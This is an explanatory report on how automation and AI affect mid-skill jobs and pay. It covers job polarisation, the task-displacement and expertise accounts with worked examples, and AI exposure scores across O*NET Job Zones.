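Averages by occupation hide this because pay varies widely within a job. In 1983, only three of 330 occupations had an average wage that would put a worker in the lowest-paid tenth. Pay in the worst-paid occupations has also risen. Almost 70% of their workers were in the bottom wage group in the early 1970s, but only half were by 2018. The number of jobs in low-wage occupations can therefore grow while the number of low-wage workers falls.

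Hunt and Nunn then returned to the usual ranking of occupations and found that changes to the Census Bureau's occupation codes had distorted the employment records. The Bureau redefines the codes every ten years, and the 2000 revision was so large that even carefully matched codes leave sudden jumps in employment. One survey used both the old and new codes from 2000 to 2002, which let the two researchers correct for the break. After the correction, the share of employment in low-wage occupations rose only between 2002 and 2012. Computers had been spreading through offices and factories for decades by then, so Hunt and Nunn concluded that computerisation cannot explain both rising inequality and polarisation.

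This weakens the claim that computers pushed people down into low-wage work from the 1980s onwards, but it does less damage to the claim about the middle. Hunt and Nunn describe the middle-wage share of employment as clearly falling and the high-wage share as clearly rising, so the dispute is over the low-wage share. They also distinguish absolute polarisation, in which the low-wage share has to rise, from relative polarisation, in which it only has to do better than the middle-wage share. A flat low-wage share and a falling middle-wage share would therefore count as relative polarisation.

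Hunt and Nunn estimated that if the workforce's age and education had stayed at their 1979 levels, the bottom wage group would have grown considerably and the upper two would have shrunk. That would be a shift towards low wages rather than polarisation, but it suggests that rising education hid how badly workers with a given education fared. Hunt and Nunn also noted that a rising share of people without a college degree work in low-wage occupations. These workers may be experiencing a hollowing-out that the totals do not show, because there are fewer of them every year.

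### Whether it explains pay

In a 2013 paper for the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, Lawrence Mishel, Heidi Shierholz and John Schmitt disputed the claim that job polarisation explains why American wages became so unequal. They took no position on whether computers had polarised employment.

For that claim to hold, technology must change the demand for tasks, which must then change how many people each occupation employs, what the occupation pays, and finally the overall spread of wages. Mishel and his co-authors found little or no connection between an occupation's growth over a decade and the growth of its pay. The mismatch is clearest in service jobs. Nearly all their wage growth over several decades came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat, and their share grew mostly in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. If rising demand had been pulling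 people into these jobs, pay and employment should have risen together.

Defenders of the account can accept this point and still argue that middle-wage employment dipped. In the three-skill model, low-skill pay can fall while low-skill employment grows, if enough displaced workers move into low-skill jobs. Autor made a similar point in a 2015 passage that Hunt and Nunn quote, saying he would not expect polarised employment to produce polarised wages "except in tight labor markets". The late 1990s were such a time. But a theory that allows pay at the bottom to rise or fall gets little support from either outcome. Hunt and Nunn add that 86% of the rise in wage inequality between 1973 and 2018 took place within occupations, which a theory about the mix of occupations cannot explain.

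The Economic Policy Institute paper also found that middle-wage occupations had been shrinking since at least 1950, long before most firms had a computer. These occupations included two groups with different histories. *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2025) summarises patent research which found that, between 1940 and 1980, production jobs were highly exposed to inventions that replaced workers, while office clerks were highly exposed to inventions that complemented them. Clerical work grew in those decades, as office machines created demand for people who could file, type and add up, but computers later reversed that growth. The long decline of middle-wage work was therefore partly a decline in factory jobs, and only the later clerical decline is distinctively due to computers.

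### Whether it is over

Deming and his co-authors divided American occupations into three pay groups and followed each group's share of employment from 1980. Polarisation was strong from 2000 to 2010 and much weaker from 2010 to 2016. The pattern changed between 2016 and 2022, when the low and middle groups each lost about two percentage points and the high group gained slightly more than four. Deming and his co-authors call this skill upgrading. A second survey gives similar results up to 2024.

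Even the timing of the earlier dip is uncertain. The Economic Policy Institute paper ranked detailed occupations by pay and found that, in the 2000s, employment grew at the bottom but was flat in the middle and at the top. Deming and colleagues, using three broad groups, found large gains at both ends in the same decade. Some of the difference may come from the years covered, since the earlier paper could not cover the whole recovery from the 2008 recession, but a pattern that depends this much on method is weak evidence.

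Low-wage jobs such as home health aides, cleaners and food workers grew quickly in the 1990s and 2000s, but their growth stalled in the early 2010s. Deming and his co-authors attribute this mainly to rising wages for low-paid work, which made these workers expensive to hire, and only indirectly to technology. Middle-wage jobs kept shrinking. Office and administrative support lost 12% of its employment share in one decade and another 22% between 2012 and 2022. Using federal pay records, Roh and Wilmers also found low-wage jobs gaining on middle-earning occupations that were still in decline.

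So the routine part of the account held up, but the dip in the middle disappeared. The pattern of losses at the bottom and in the middle and gains at the top resembles neither the U claim nor the hump claim. Language models cannot have caused any of this, because they barely existed in 2022. For the years since, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no economy-wide job displacement in payroll data running to June 2026, although young workers in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind.

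The change was also slow by historical standards. Deming and his co-authors added up the changes in every occupation group's share of employment for each decade back to 1880. They found that the years from 1990 to 2017, when economists discovered and named job polarisation, were the most stable on record. The shift out of farming between 1940 and 1970 moved far more people. If AI changes the mix of jobs as gradually as computers did, several years of little change in the figures would not rule out a large effect.

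### Why "routine" does not carry over to AI

The account applies to AI only if AI, like earlier software, replaces routine tasks first. That cannot be a general principle, because the 2003 paper's definition of routine tasks depends on how machines worked at the time, when a programmer had to know the rules. Deming and colleagues explain that a machine learning program instead infers patterns from examples, including rules that the people who produced the examples could not have stated. People still know more than they can put into words, as Polanyi observed, but this no longer limits what a machine can do.

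Computers can now do many of the tasks that Autor and colleagues gave as examples of nonroutine work in 2003. Two of these, reading the handwriting on a cheque and driving through a city, were easy for most adults, and software now does both. The paper also observed that very few computer technologies could solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments, and it quoted a computer scientist who said that the language programs of the day could not handle idioms or ungrammatical sentences. Language models can handle all of these. The paper anticipated this possibility in a footnote, which mentions neural networks as a technology in development that had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

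In the three-skill model, Acemoglu and Autor put the machines in the middle of the line because routine tasks were there, but the mathematics doesn't require it. If AI took over the tasks from 0.75 to 0.95 instead, high-skill workers would be squeezed and would compete for tasks that the middle group used to do, and employment would fall at the top. The examples that Deming and his co-authors give, such as predicting legal liability from the wording of a contract or finding disease in a medical image, belong at the high-skill end.

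Some middle-wage jobs remain vulnerable, though for a different reason. Computers rarely took over a whole job. The 2003 paper notes that cash machines replaced much of a bank teller's work even though they could not check a signature or make polite conversation. Tellers kept the tasks that nobody could write rules for, but answering customers' questions is now within a language model's reach. So is handling an invoice in an odd format or a complaint that fits no category on the form. AI may therefore continue the decline of clerical work by taking over tasks that conventional software could not do. Deming and his co-authors expect routine office jobs to keep shrinking. Language models do not pose the same threat to machinists, whose jobs the old theory put among the most threatened.

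Even with conventional software, how routine a job was did not reliably predict its employment. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) revisits a 2017 forecast by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who put 47% of US employment at high risk of computerisation. They gave accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and tax preparation each a probability of at least 97%. Employment in that group grew by 19% over the next seven years, and it doubled from 0.6 million to 1.2 million between 1990 and 2024. Some of the growth may come from companies outsourcing work that their own clerks once did, so it doesn't prove that bookkeepers' jobs are safe. It does show that an industry can grow even when its tasks are well suited to computers.

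AI can also change who is able to do a task without taking the task over, a possibility the routine account leaves out. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) distinguish between AI speeding tasks up, automating them, and making them simpler in their model of AI and wages. Taxi driving is an example of simplification. In Yokohama, an AI program that suggests routes removed most of the advantage that expert drivers had over novices. In London, where cabbies spend years memorising the streets, there are as many cabbies as ever, but their earnings fell by about 10% when Uber arrived with drivers who relied on satellite navigation. The National Academies cites both cases as a loss in the value of expertise, which job counts alone would not have revealed.

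In the model, simplification moves a threshold instead of removing a segment. Suppose that, in the economy of 100 workers before the machines arrived, AI helps middle-skill workers do the tasks from 0.70 to 0.72, which used to need a high-skill worker. If the lower threshold and total income stay the same, middle-skill pay rises from $20 to $20.80 and high-skill pay falls from $24 to $22.40. A paralegal who can now draft what only a lawyer could draft before is in the position of these middle-skill workers. But if AI lets low-skill workers do the simplest of the middle group's tasks, the lower threshold moves up and the middle group loses, much as the London cabbies did. The same program could help middle-skill workers in one occupation and hurt them in another with the same pay and Job Zone.

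## How taking over tasks changes jobs and pay

When a machine takes over some of people's tasks, the effect on them depends on how many tasks they lose and which ones. One economic account of pay focuses on the number of tasks lost, and another on their difficulty. The two can make opposite predictions about the same job, and neither assumes that mid-skill jobs lose most.

### Losing a share of the work

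*Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2022) sorts American workers into groups by traits such as education, age and sex. As in the three-skill model, a group's pay depends on the share of the economy's tasks it does.

Automation pushes a group's pay in two directions. The displacement effect lowers it, because the group now does a smaller share of the tasks. The productivity effect raises it, because cheaper production increases total output and therefore spending on the tasks that people still do. New tasks have the opposite effect to displacement, because they give people work that machines cannot yet do.

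In its simplest form, which ignores competition between groups and shifts of spending between industries, the formula for a group's pay is:

Δ ln w = (Δ ln y − D) / σ

Here w is the group's hourly pay, y is the economy's total output, and D is the share of the group's tasks that machines have taken over. "Δ ln" is roughly the percentage change, and σ measures how easily the economy can substitute one task for another. Output growth affects every group equally, so the gap between two groups' pay changes by the difference between their values of D, divided by σ.

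Suppose a group earns a quarter of national income and loses a fifth of its tasks to machines, which is 5% of all the work in the economy. If the machines do those tasks 30% more cheaply, total output grows by about 1.5%. With σ equal to 1, the group's pay falls by about 18.5% and everyone else's rises by 1.5%. If the machines save only 5%, output grows by 0.25%, so the group loses slightly more and everyone else gains almost nothing.

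Under the formula, the group with the highest D loses the most. That group could be clerical workers or graduates, so the formula supports the dip claim only if middle groups lose the largest share of their tasks.

Nobody kept a record of which tasks each group lost, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated D indirectly. They explain in the paper's supplement that, for each industry, they multiply the share of the group's pay that comes from the industry, the group's concentration in the industry's routine jobs relative to the industry's workers overall, and the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income. They then add up the results for all industries. For example, suppose a group earns 60% of its pay in the car industry and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs as car workers overall. If labour's share of the car industry's income has fallen by 20%, and the group's other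 industries have not automated, D is 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 18%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute between 50% and 70% of the changes in the US wage structure over four decades to groups of workers who specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. But a version of their measure that uses the whole fall in labour's share of income would count falls with other causes as automation, such as those that occur when a few firms gain the power to raise prices. The 70% figure also depends on the assumption that machines take routine work, which is a poor guide to what AI will do.

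The result is about groups of people rather than jobs. Men with a high school diploma include electricians, cashiers and security guards, so a fall in their relative pay could come from any of several Job Zones. Competition between groups also spreads the loss. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that people who lose routine work mostly push down the pay of less educated workers, according to a later paper by Autor. Some of a pay loss that starts in the middle therefore shifts to the bottom, which makes any dip in the middle shallower.

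New tasks could offset displacement, but they may not go to the people who lost the old ones. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* summarises 2026 research by Autor and three co-authors, who found that people doing new kinds of work are paid more because few others have the expertise. Factories built during the Second World War, for instance, seem to have moved local workers into better-paid and more expert jobs. That is encouraging for mid-skill workers, but it depended on huge public spending in particular places.

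### Losing the hard part or the easy part

In the formula, losing a fifth of one's tasks has the same effect whichever tasks they are. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect depends heavily on whether the lost tasks were harder or easier than the rest of the job.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did many routine tasks that computers could take over. For accounting clerks, these were mostly the easier part of the job, such as basic bookkeeping, and the work that remained was solving problems that required specialised knowledge. For inventory clerks, the routine tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and working out prices, were the harder part, and the work that remained was mostly counting, stocking and weighing.

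Autor and Thompson assume that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. They also assume that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines have not taken over. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation. If a machine takes over that task, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend more time on the hard ones and produce more, so their pay rises. No new people qualify, so the occupation shrinks relative to those that have become easier to enter.

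The two clerical jobs fit this prediction. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations, since two well-chosen jobs are weak evidence. They scored the difficulty of thousands of tasks by the rarity of the words in each task description, because specialists tend to have their own words for things that other people seldom discuss. "Luminance", for example, is roughly a thousand times rarer than "color". A word scores highest if it is both rare and concentrated in a few subjects, as "elasticity" is in economics. "Pernicious" is rare but appears in many fields,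 so it is a weaker sign of expertise.

The scores are crude but track pay. In 2018, occupations with expertise scores one standard deviation higher paid about 36% more on average, and much of that difference remained even among occupations whose workers had similar schooling. The method does badly with managers, because their task descriptions use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Among managers, higher scores went with lower pay.

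To find out which tasks each occupation gained or lost, Autor and Thompson compared the Labor Department's 1977 descriptions with those in O*NET in 2018. They used a language model to match tasks with similar meanings and counted unmatched tasks as removed or added. With this method, a change of tools can be counted as a change of work. For example, file clerks were counted as losing the task of entering data with a keypunch machine and gaining the task of entering data into a computer.

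| Change in an occupation over a decade | Pay compared with other occupations | Employment compared with other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise rises by a tenth of a standard deviation | About 2% higher | About 5% lower |
| Number of tasks rises by 10% | About 3% higher | About 14% higher |

A change in the number of tasks moves pay and employment in the same direction, as a change in customers' demand would. A change in the expertise a job requires moves them in opposite directions, as a change in the supply of qualified workers would. This second pattern is the best evidence for distinguishing the two accounts, because a theory that only counts tasks would not predict it.

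However, changes in expertise alone account for less than 4% of the variation in pay growth across occupations and about 2% of the variation in employment growth. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may have fallen because computers made them so productive that employers needed fewer of them, rather than because of a shortage of qualified people.

To isolate the effect of automation on expertise, they then calculated how each occupation's average expertise would change if every routine task it had in 1977 disappeared. About half the occupations would gain expertise and about half would lose it. Pay rose relative to other jobs in the first group and fell in the second.

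This split matters for the dip claim because it separates jobs with similar pay. According to 2026 lecture slides by Autor and Thompson, also titled *Expertise*, accounting clerks ranked at the 28th percentile of pay in 1980 and payroll clerks at the 33rd. If both had lost all their routine tasks, accounting clerks' expertise would have risen by about two standard deviations and payroll clerks' would have fallen by about as much, so the average for the two jobs would have barely changed.

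The employment result is weaker. In the full set of occupations, the predicted change in expertise had no clear effect on employment. The effect was strong only after Autor and Thompson excluded four occupations that had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They excluded these because their model assumes every occupation keeps some tasks that machines cannot do. But the dip claim is about clerks and machine operators, so the expertise account describes middle jobs that survive automation better than it describes those that don't.

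It also complicates the dip claim, which predicts a fall in employment or pay. If the main change is in expertise, a middle occupation will usually lose on one measure and gain on the other. Employment could then show a dip around Zone 3 while pay shows a bulge.

### Could AI rebuild the middle?

In contrast to the dip claim, Autor (2024) argues in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* that AI could restore the mid-skill jobs that computers reduced, by helping people with moderate training do some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors. He calls this a claim about what is possible, not a forecast.

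In Autor's account, artisans before the factory era needed years of training and a great deal of judgement. Mass production replaced many of them and eventually created a large group of workers who needed schooling and skill but little discretion, such as machinists, typists and bookkeepers. Computers took over much of that work and gave professionals more information to base decisions on, so decision-making and high pay became concentrated among people with degrees. Autor thinks AI can reverse this because it can learn from examples and help with decisions that no set of rules covers. Some premises of this argument have much better support than others.

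The best-supported claim is that people earn more when their expertise is both useful and scarce. Air traffic controllers and crossing guards both prevent collisions, but in 2022 the controllers' median pay was $132,250 and the guards' was $33,380. Most controllers could do a guard's job, but the reverse is rarely true. The link between expertise scores and pay across 303 occupations also supports this claim.

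The same premise limits how much mid-skill workers can gain. If AI lets many more people do expert work, expertise becomes less scarce and its price falls. Autor acknowledges the general point, writing that "if everyone is expert, no one is expert." A paralegal who takes over part of a lawyer's work therefore gains partly at the lawyer's expense.

Another premise is that AI will support people's judgement instead of replacing it. In 2024, Autor described AI as unreliable with facts and numbers but good at knowledge that people find hard to put into words. *Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) adds that a tool that works alone, such as a spreadsheet, has to be almost flawless, while a tool that helps an expert, such as a doctor's stethoscope, can be useful despite its mistakes.

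This is a good reason to expect people to stay involved while AI makes frequent mistakes, but it gets weaker as AI improves. A program reliable enough to guide a medical assistant through a diagnosis may not be far from one that can make the diagnosis alone. Mid-skill workers might therefore benefit for only a few years, and the theory doesn't predict how many.

The argument also holds only if the tools mainly help people who already have some training. Autor compares such tools to a pneumatic nail gun, which saves a roofer time but is dangerous in a hobbyist's hands. If a tool works equally well for anyone, mid-skill workers lose the advantage their training gave them, as London cab drivers did.

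Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics to show how much this depends on design. The United States had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000, and O*NET has placed them in Zone 3.

One tool for aircraft mechanics uses cameras and sensors to direct every step, so that someone with basic mechanical skill can maintain a plane. Airlines would no longer need to pay for more advanced skills, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. A second tool analyses a trained mechanic's photographs and notes, recommends tests and fills in the paperwork. Mechanics could then make harder repairs, but experienced ones might face competition from novices. A third trains mechanics to maintain spacecraft. That work is growing quickly and few people can do it yet, so the newcomers would take little work from anyone else.

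Only the last tool creates new tasks, the one kind of technological change that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson consider unambiguously good for workers. The tool that rebuilds the middle in Autor's 2024 sense is more like the second tool. It raises the skills of people who have some training, which helps them but not necessarily the workers just above them.

Employers also have to want such tools, and Autor's later work gives reason to doubt his earlier hope. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that leading firms see better returns in automating expertise than in making workers' skills more valuable, and that many AI researchers aim for machines that outperform people at everything. The three economists expect companies to build too few tools that help workers, and propose nine policy directions, including tax changes and investment in health care and education.

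The law can also limit how far AI rebuilds mid-skill jobs. Aircraft mechanics must pass federal exams to become certified, and uncertified mechanics must work under the supervision of a certified one. Similar rules restrict who may give legal advice or prescribe drugs. Even if AI made a paralegal as good as a lawyer at some restricted task, the paralegal could not offer that service independently unless the rules changed.

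Several well-known studies found that AI helps weaker workers most, but they compared people doing the same kind of work, so they are weak evidence that AI will help middle jobs catch up with high ones. In a 2023 experiment by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, 453 college-educated professionals did short writing tasks, and access to ChatGPT narrowed the gap between the better and worse writers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Novices handled about a third more problems per hour, while the most experienced agents gained very little.

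Both studies compared people who did the same kind of work, whereas Autor's argument is about people in different jobs. AI can narrow the productivity gap within each job without changing the gap between jobs. Suppose a novice paralegal produces work worth $40 an hour and an experienced one $60, while a novice lawyer produces $160 and an experienced one $240. If AI makes the novices 40% more productive and the experienced workers 10% more productive, the paralegals produce $56 and $66, and the lawyers $224 and $264. Within each job, experienced workers' lead over novices falls from 50% to 18%, but the average lawyer still produces four times as much as the average paralegal.

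The studies also measured output rather than pay, and everyone in them was already qualified for the work. A direct test of the argument would give lawyers' tasks to paralegals using AI and compare their results with lawyers' results. It would also need to include people with no legal training, because if they did as well as the paralegals, the paralegals' training would no longer protect their pay.

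### Ten tasks, three of them lost

An invented example shows what each account predicts for one mid-skill occupation. Suppose an aircraft mechanic's job consists of ten tasks that take equal time. The three easiest are desk tasks: ordering parts, filling in logs and looking up procedures. Four are hands-on repairs. The three hardest are diagnostic: interpreting sensor data, tracing a fault that comes and goes, and choosing between possible repairs. There are 100 mechanics, each earning $40 an hour.

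In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, the mechanics lose 30% of their tasks whether AI takes over the desk work or the diagnosis. If σ is 1 and cheaper production raises spending on the remaining tasks by 10%, the mechanics' total pay falls from $4,000 an hour to 0.7 × 1.1 × $4,000 = $3,080. If they cannot do any other job, all 100 stay and earn $30.80 an hour. If they can get equally good jobs elsewhere at $40 an hour, 23 leave and 77 stay at their old pay. In practice the result would probably fall between these two.

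On Autor and Thompson's account, if AI takes over a mechanic's desk work, the remaining work is harder on average, so pay should rise while employment should stay flat or fall. If AI takes over diagnosis instead, people who could never have traced an intermittent fault can become mechanics, so employment should rise and pay should fall.

For a rough calculation from their estimates, suppose that losing the desk tasks raises the job's expertise score by one standard deviation, a large change in their data, and that losing the diagnostic tasks lowers it by the same amount. In both cases, the mechanics also have 30% fewer tasks, which lowers pay by about 10% and employment by about 35%.

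| Account | AI takes over the three easiest tasks | AI takes over the three hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task displacement, mechanics cannot change jobs | 100 mechanics at $30.80 | 100 mechanics at $30.80 |
| Task displacement, mechanics can leave for $40 jobs | 77 mechanics at $40 | 77 mechanics at $40 |
| Expertise, score changes by one standard deviation | 39 mechanics at $43 | 108 mechanics at $30 |
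| Expertise, score changes by half a standard deviation | 50 mechanics at $39.50 | 84 mechanics at $33 |
| Rebuilding the middle | More mechanics at higher pay, if they take over some of engineers' work | Lower pay, because mechanics have less expertise for AI to extend |

The signs in the third row match the theory, but in the fourth row employment falls in both cases and pay does not rise in either, because the change in expertise is too small to outweigh the loss of 30% of the tasks. On these estimates, losing the easy tasks raises pay only if expertise rises by more than about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and losing the hard tasks raises employment only if expertise falls by more than about 0.8. The calculation applies averages from 1980 to 2018 to a single job, so the exact numbers mean little. Still, it shows that AI taking over the boring parts of a job can reduce employment without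 raising pay.

Autor's hope also requires the mechanics to fill the free time with harder work. If AI did the paperwork and helped them with three tasks that only engineers could do before, the mechanics would have ten tasks again and a larger share of the pay bill, and some engineers would lose work to them. The dip claim would then be wrong about mechanics, even though AI had taken over just as many of their old tasks.

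### Why a job can outlast most of its tasks

All these predictions assume that an employer can take tasks out of a job and leave the rest intact, which is often difficult. Autor and Thompson give the example of travel expenses. Almost every professional files receipts, simple work that nobody regards as part of their expertise. Yet it is hard to hand over completely, because only the traveller knows why each expense was necessary.

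The economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu develop this idea in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) quotes their view that most jobs are "bundles of tasks that must be performed together" and uses radiologists as an example. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within five or perhaps ten years. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products that US regulators have cleared, yet radiologists are in short supply and some hospitals have had backlogs of more than a month.

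Besides reading scans, radiologists check what they see against the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to others and sign the report. If software read the scans, the hospital would still have to pay someone who understood them to do the other tasks, so it would save less than you would expect from the list of automatable tasks.

Bundling explains why radiology survives as an occupation, but not why it grows. A job that AI speeds up loses workers unless demand grows as fast as output per worker, however tightly its tasks fit together. An ageing population has increased demand for radiology, so what has happened to radiologists reflects this demand as well as the structure of their job.

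Pay also depends on how evenly AI affects the tasks in a job. According to Autor and Thompson's summary, Menaka Hampole and colleagues showed in 2025 that when AI affects some of an occupation's tasks much more than others, workers can move their effort to the less affected ones, which can offset part or all of their loss in pay. AI could therefore affect pay differently in two occupations with the same average exposure. An office manager whose software writes the letters can spend more time dealing with staff and suppliers, but a typist has no other tasks to move to.

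Radiologists are in Zone 5, so their case is weak evidence about the middle. The clerks and machine operators in Autor and Thompson's data had fewer other tasks to do if machines took over part of their work. A language model that Autor and Thompson used to sort the 1977 tasks classified every task of typists, mail carriers and bank tellers as routine. Telephone operators did little except connect calls, and their occupation collapsed once machines could do that.

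Even so, a list of tasks can be a poor guide to whether a job will survive. Bank tellers remained after cash machines arrived, even though classifying their tasks as routine implied that computers would leave them nothing to do. An employer may keep a person at the counter to reassure worried customers, even if the job description doesn't mention it.

Employers can also split up tasks that once went together. In Autor's account of mass production, a blacksmith filed each part of a musket to fit that particular gun, so one person had to do the whole job. Factories broke such work into simple steps that less skilled people could do with machines, and much of the artisans' expertise lost its value. The imaginary tool that directs an untrained mechanic through every step would do something similar to aircraft maintenance. Federal certification is currently an obstacle, and so is the difficulty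 of describing a strange engine noise to someone who isn't there to hear it.

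## Which preparation levels AI could affect: exposure scores

AI can take over tasks in a mid-skill job, or make them easier, only if it is able to do them. Researchers use exposure scores to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do. They rate every task in the occupation, combine the ratings into one score, and compare scores across Job Zones or pay levels.

The results bear most directly on the U claim, which predicts that exposure is lowest in Zone 3. Most scores designed for language models instead rise from Zone 1 to Zone 4, then level off or fall slightly in Zone 5. Some other scores are highest for low-paid jobs or clerical work, mainly because they measure something else.

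### How to score an occupation

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked whether a language model could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 O*NET tasks with no loss of quality. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Raters gave each task one of four labels.

| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time, or quality would suffer | Cleaning or repairing equipment after an inspection |
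| E1 | A chatbot alone can halve the time | Translating a text |
| E2 | A chatbot alone is not enough, but software built on the model could halve the time | Searching a company's own documents |
| E3 | The model could halve the time if it could also handle images | Reading text from scanned pages |

Eloundou and colleagues produced one set of ratings themselves, with help from contractors who had experience of reviewing OpenAI's models. GPT-4 produced another. For the analysis, they merged E3 into E2 and calculated three scores for each occupation:

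α (alpha) = share of tasks labelled E1

β (beta) = share labelled E1 + 0.5 × share labelled E2

ζ (zeta) = share labelled E1 + share labelled E2

Alpha counts only what a chatbot can do by itself, while zeta assumes that all the extra software exists. Beta, the default score, gives half credit to tasks that need this software (E2) because building it takes further investment.

Survey researchers have an alpha of 75.0% and a beta of 84.4% in the human ratings. An occupation with 16 tasks would get these scores if 12 tasks were E1, three were E2 and one was E0. Its alpha would be 12/16, or 75.0%, its beta (12 + 1.5)/16, or 84.4%, and its zeta 15/16, or 93.8%.

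A beta of 0.84 for survey researchers means that AI could make most of their listed tasks at least twice as fast, some of them only with software that may not exist yet. It does not mean that AI could do 84% of their work.

### The rise to Zone 4

Eloundou and colleagues averaged the scores for the occupations in each Job Zone and calculated the share of each zone's workers whose occupation has a beta above 0.5.

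| Job Zone | Alpha (human raters) | Beta (human raters) | Zeta (human raters) | Beta (GPT-4) | Workers in occupations with beta above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 35% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.45 | 26% |

The least prepared jobs are the least exposed, so exposure does not follow a U shape. Zone 3's score is about halfway between those of Zones 1 and 4. The largest increase, from 0.26 to 0.47, is between Zones 3 and 4, where a bachelor's degree becomes the usual entry requirement. If exposure reduced employment, the largest losses would be among graduates rather than workers in mid-skill jobs.

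The drop in Zone 5 is less certain than the rise before it. In the human ratings, beta falls by only 0.04, while the standard deviation across occupations is 0.21, and alpha does not fall. In GPT-4's ratings, alpha falls from 0.18 in Zone 4 to 0.13 in Zone 5, just below Zone 3's 0.14. So by GPT-4's ratings of what a chatbot can do alone, Zone 5, which includes lawyers and pharmacists, is no more exposed than Zone 3, which includes electricians.

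The middle also looks different if you rank jobs by the education they require. On the human ratings, beta averages 0.19 for middle-skill occupations that need a certificate after high school, 0.39 for those that need some college but no degree, and 0.31 for those that need an associate's degree. GPT-4's ratings average 0.53 for the "some college" group, slightly above the 0.51 for jobs that need a bachelor's degree. But the "some college" group has only 2.9 million workers, so a few large occupations could account for its score.

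Occupations that people enter through an apprenticeship, such as electrician, have an average exposure score of 0.04, which is lower than the Zone 1 average. An electrician's exposure is therefore much closer to a dishwasher's than to the Zone 3 average. This partly fits the U claim, under which the electrician should see the least change, but the dishwasher's exposure is just as low.

### Simulated workers

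The 2023 scores have become a standard input for later research. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, point out that employment studies published in 2026 still use them and that Anthropic's measure of use also depends on them. Each rating is only a label, with no explanation that a reader who doubts it could check.

Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reasoning visible in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* by having a language model play a worker whom a labour economist is interviewing. The model makes up a job title, an employer and years of experience, then divides a task into steps and estimates how many minutes each takes. It then goes through a sample chatbot request and answer, and estimates how many minutes this help would save on each step. Wan and colleagues run the simulation three times per task and use the median saving.

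In one example, a computer programmer's task of writing and revising programs has eight steps. Drafting the core algorithm takes 45 minutes, and the chatbot saves 25. Reviewing the existing code also takes 45 minutes, but the chatbot saves only 10. Across all eight steps, the chatbot saves 115 of 290 minutes, or 40%, before Wan and colleagues remove any steps that belong to a different task. They count a task as moderately exposed if AI saves at least 25% of the time and highly exposed if it saves at least 50%. A 40% saving would therefore count as moderate exposure, but it would not meet the 2023 study's threshold.

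The simulations showed less exposure than an updated version of the 2023 method, in which a language model applies a list of definitions to each task. At least half the tasks were moderately or highly exposed in 46.6% of occupations in the simulations, against 68.7% with the definitions. For a restaurant host's task of taking reservations, the definitions gave a saving of 80–100%. The simulation gave 0–25%, because a chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems cannot do much about waiting lists and phone calls.

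The two methods give different estimates of how much work is exposed, but in both, exposure rises up to Zone 4 and then levels off or falls in Zone 5. Wan and colleagues combine Zones 1 and 2, so their result doesn't show exposure in Zone 1 separately. It also doesn't independently confirm the pattern, because both methods use O*NET's task lists and a language model's ratings of what language models can do, rather than timings of real workers.

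Wan and colleagues separately tested ten models on 226 sets of work-related questions, with a language model grading the answers. The tests included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but left out some expensive frontier models. The exposure estimates do not use these test results. The estimates assume a chatbot rather than an agent that can operate a company's software, so they probably understate what the best systems could do by late 2026.

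### Scores that are highest elsewhere

Nine years before ChatGPT, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated how likely computers were to take over each of 702 occupations. Their paper, *The Future of Employment*, was the first version of their 2017 forecast. Machine learning experts labelled some of the occupations as automatable or not, and a statistical model used O*NET's occupation descriptions to extend their judgements to the rest.

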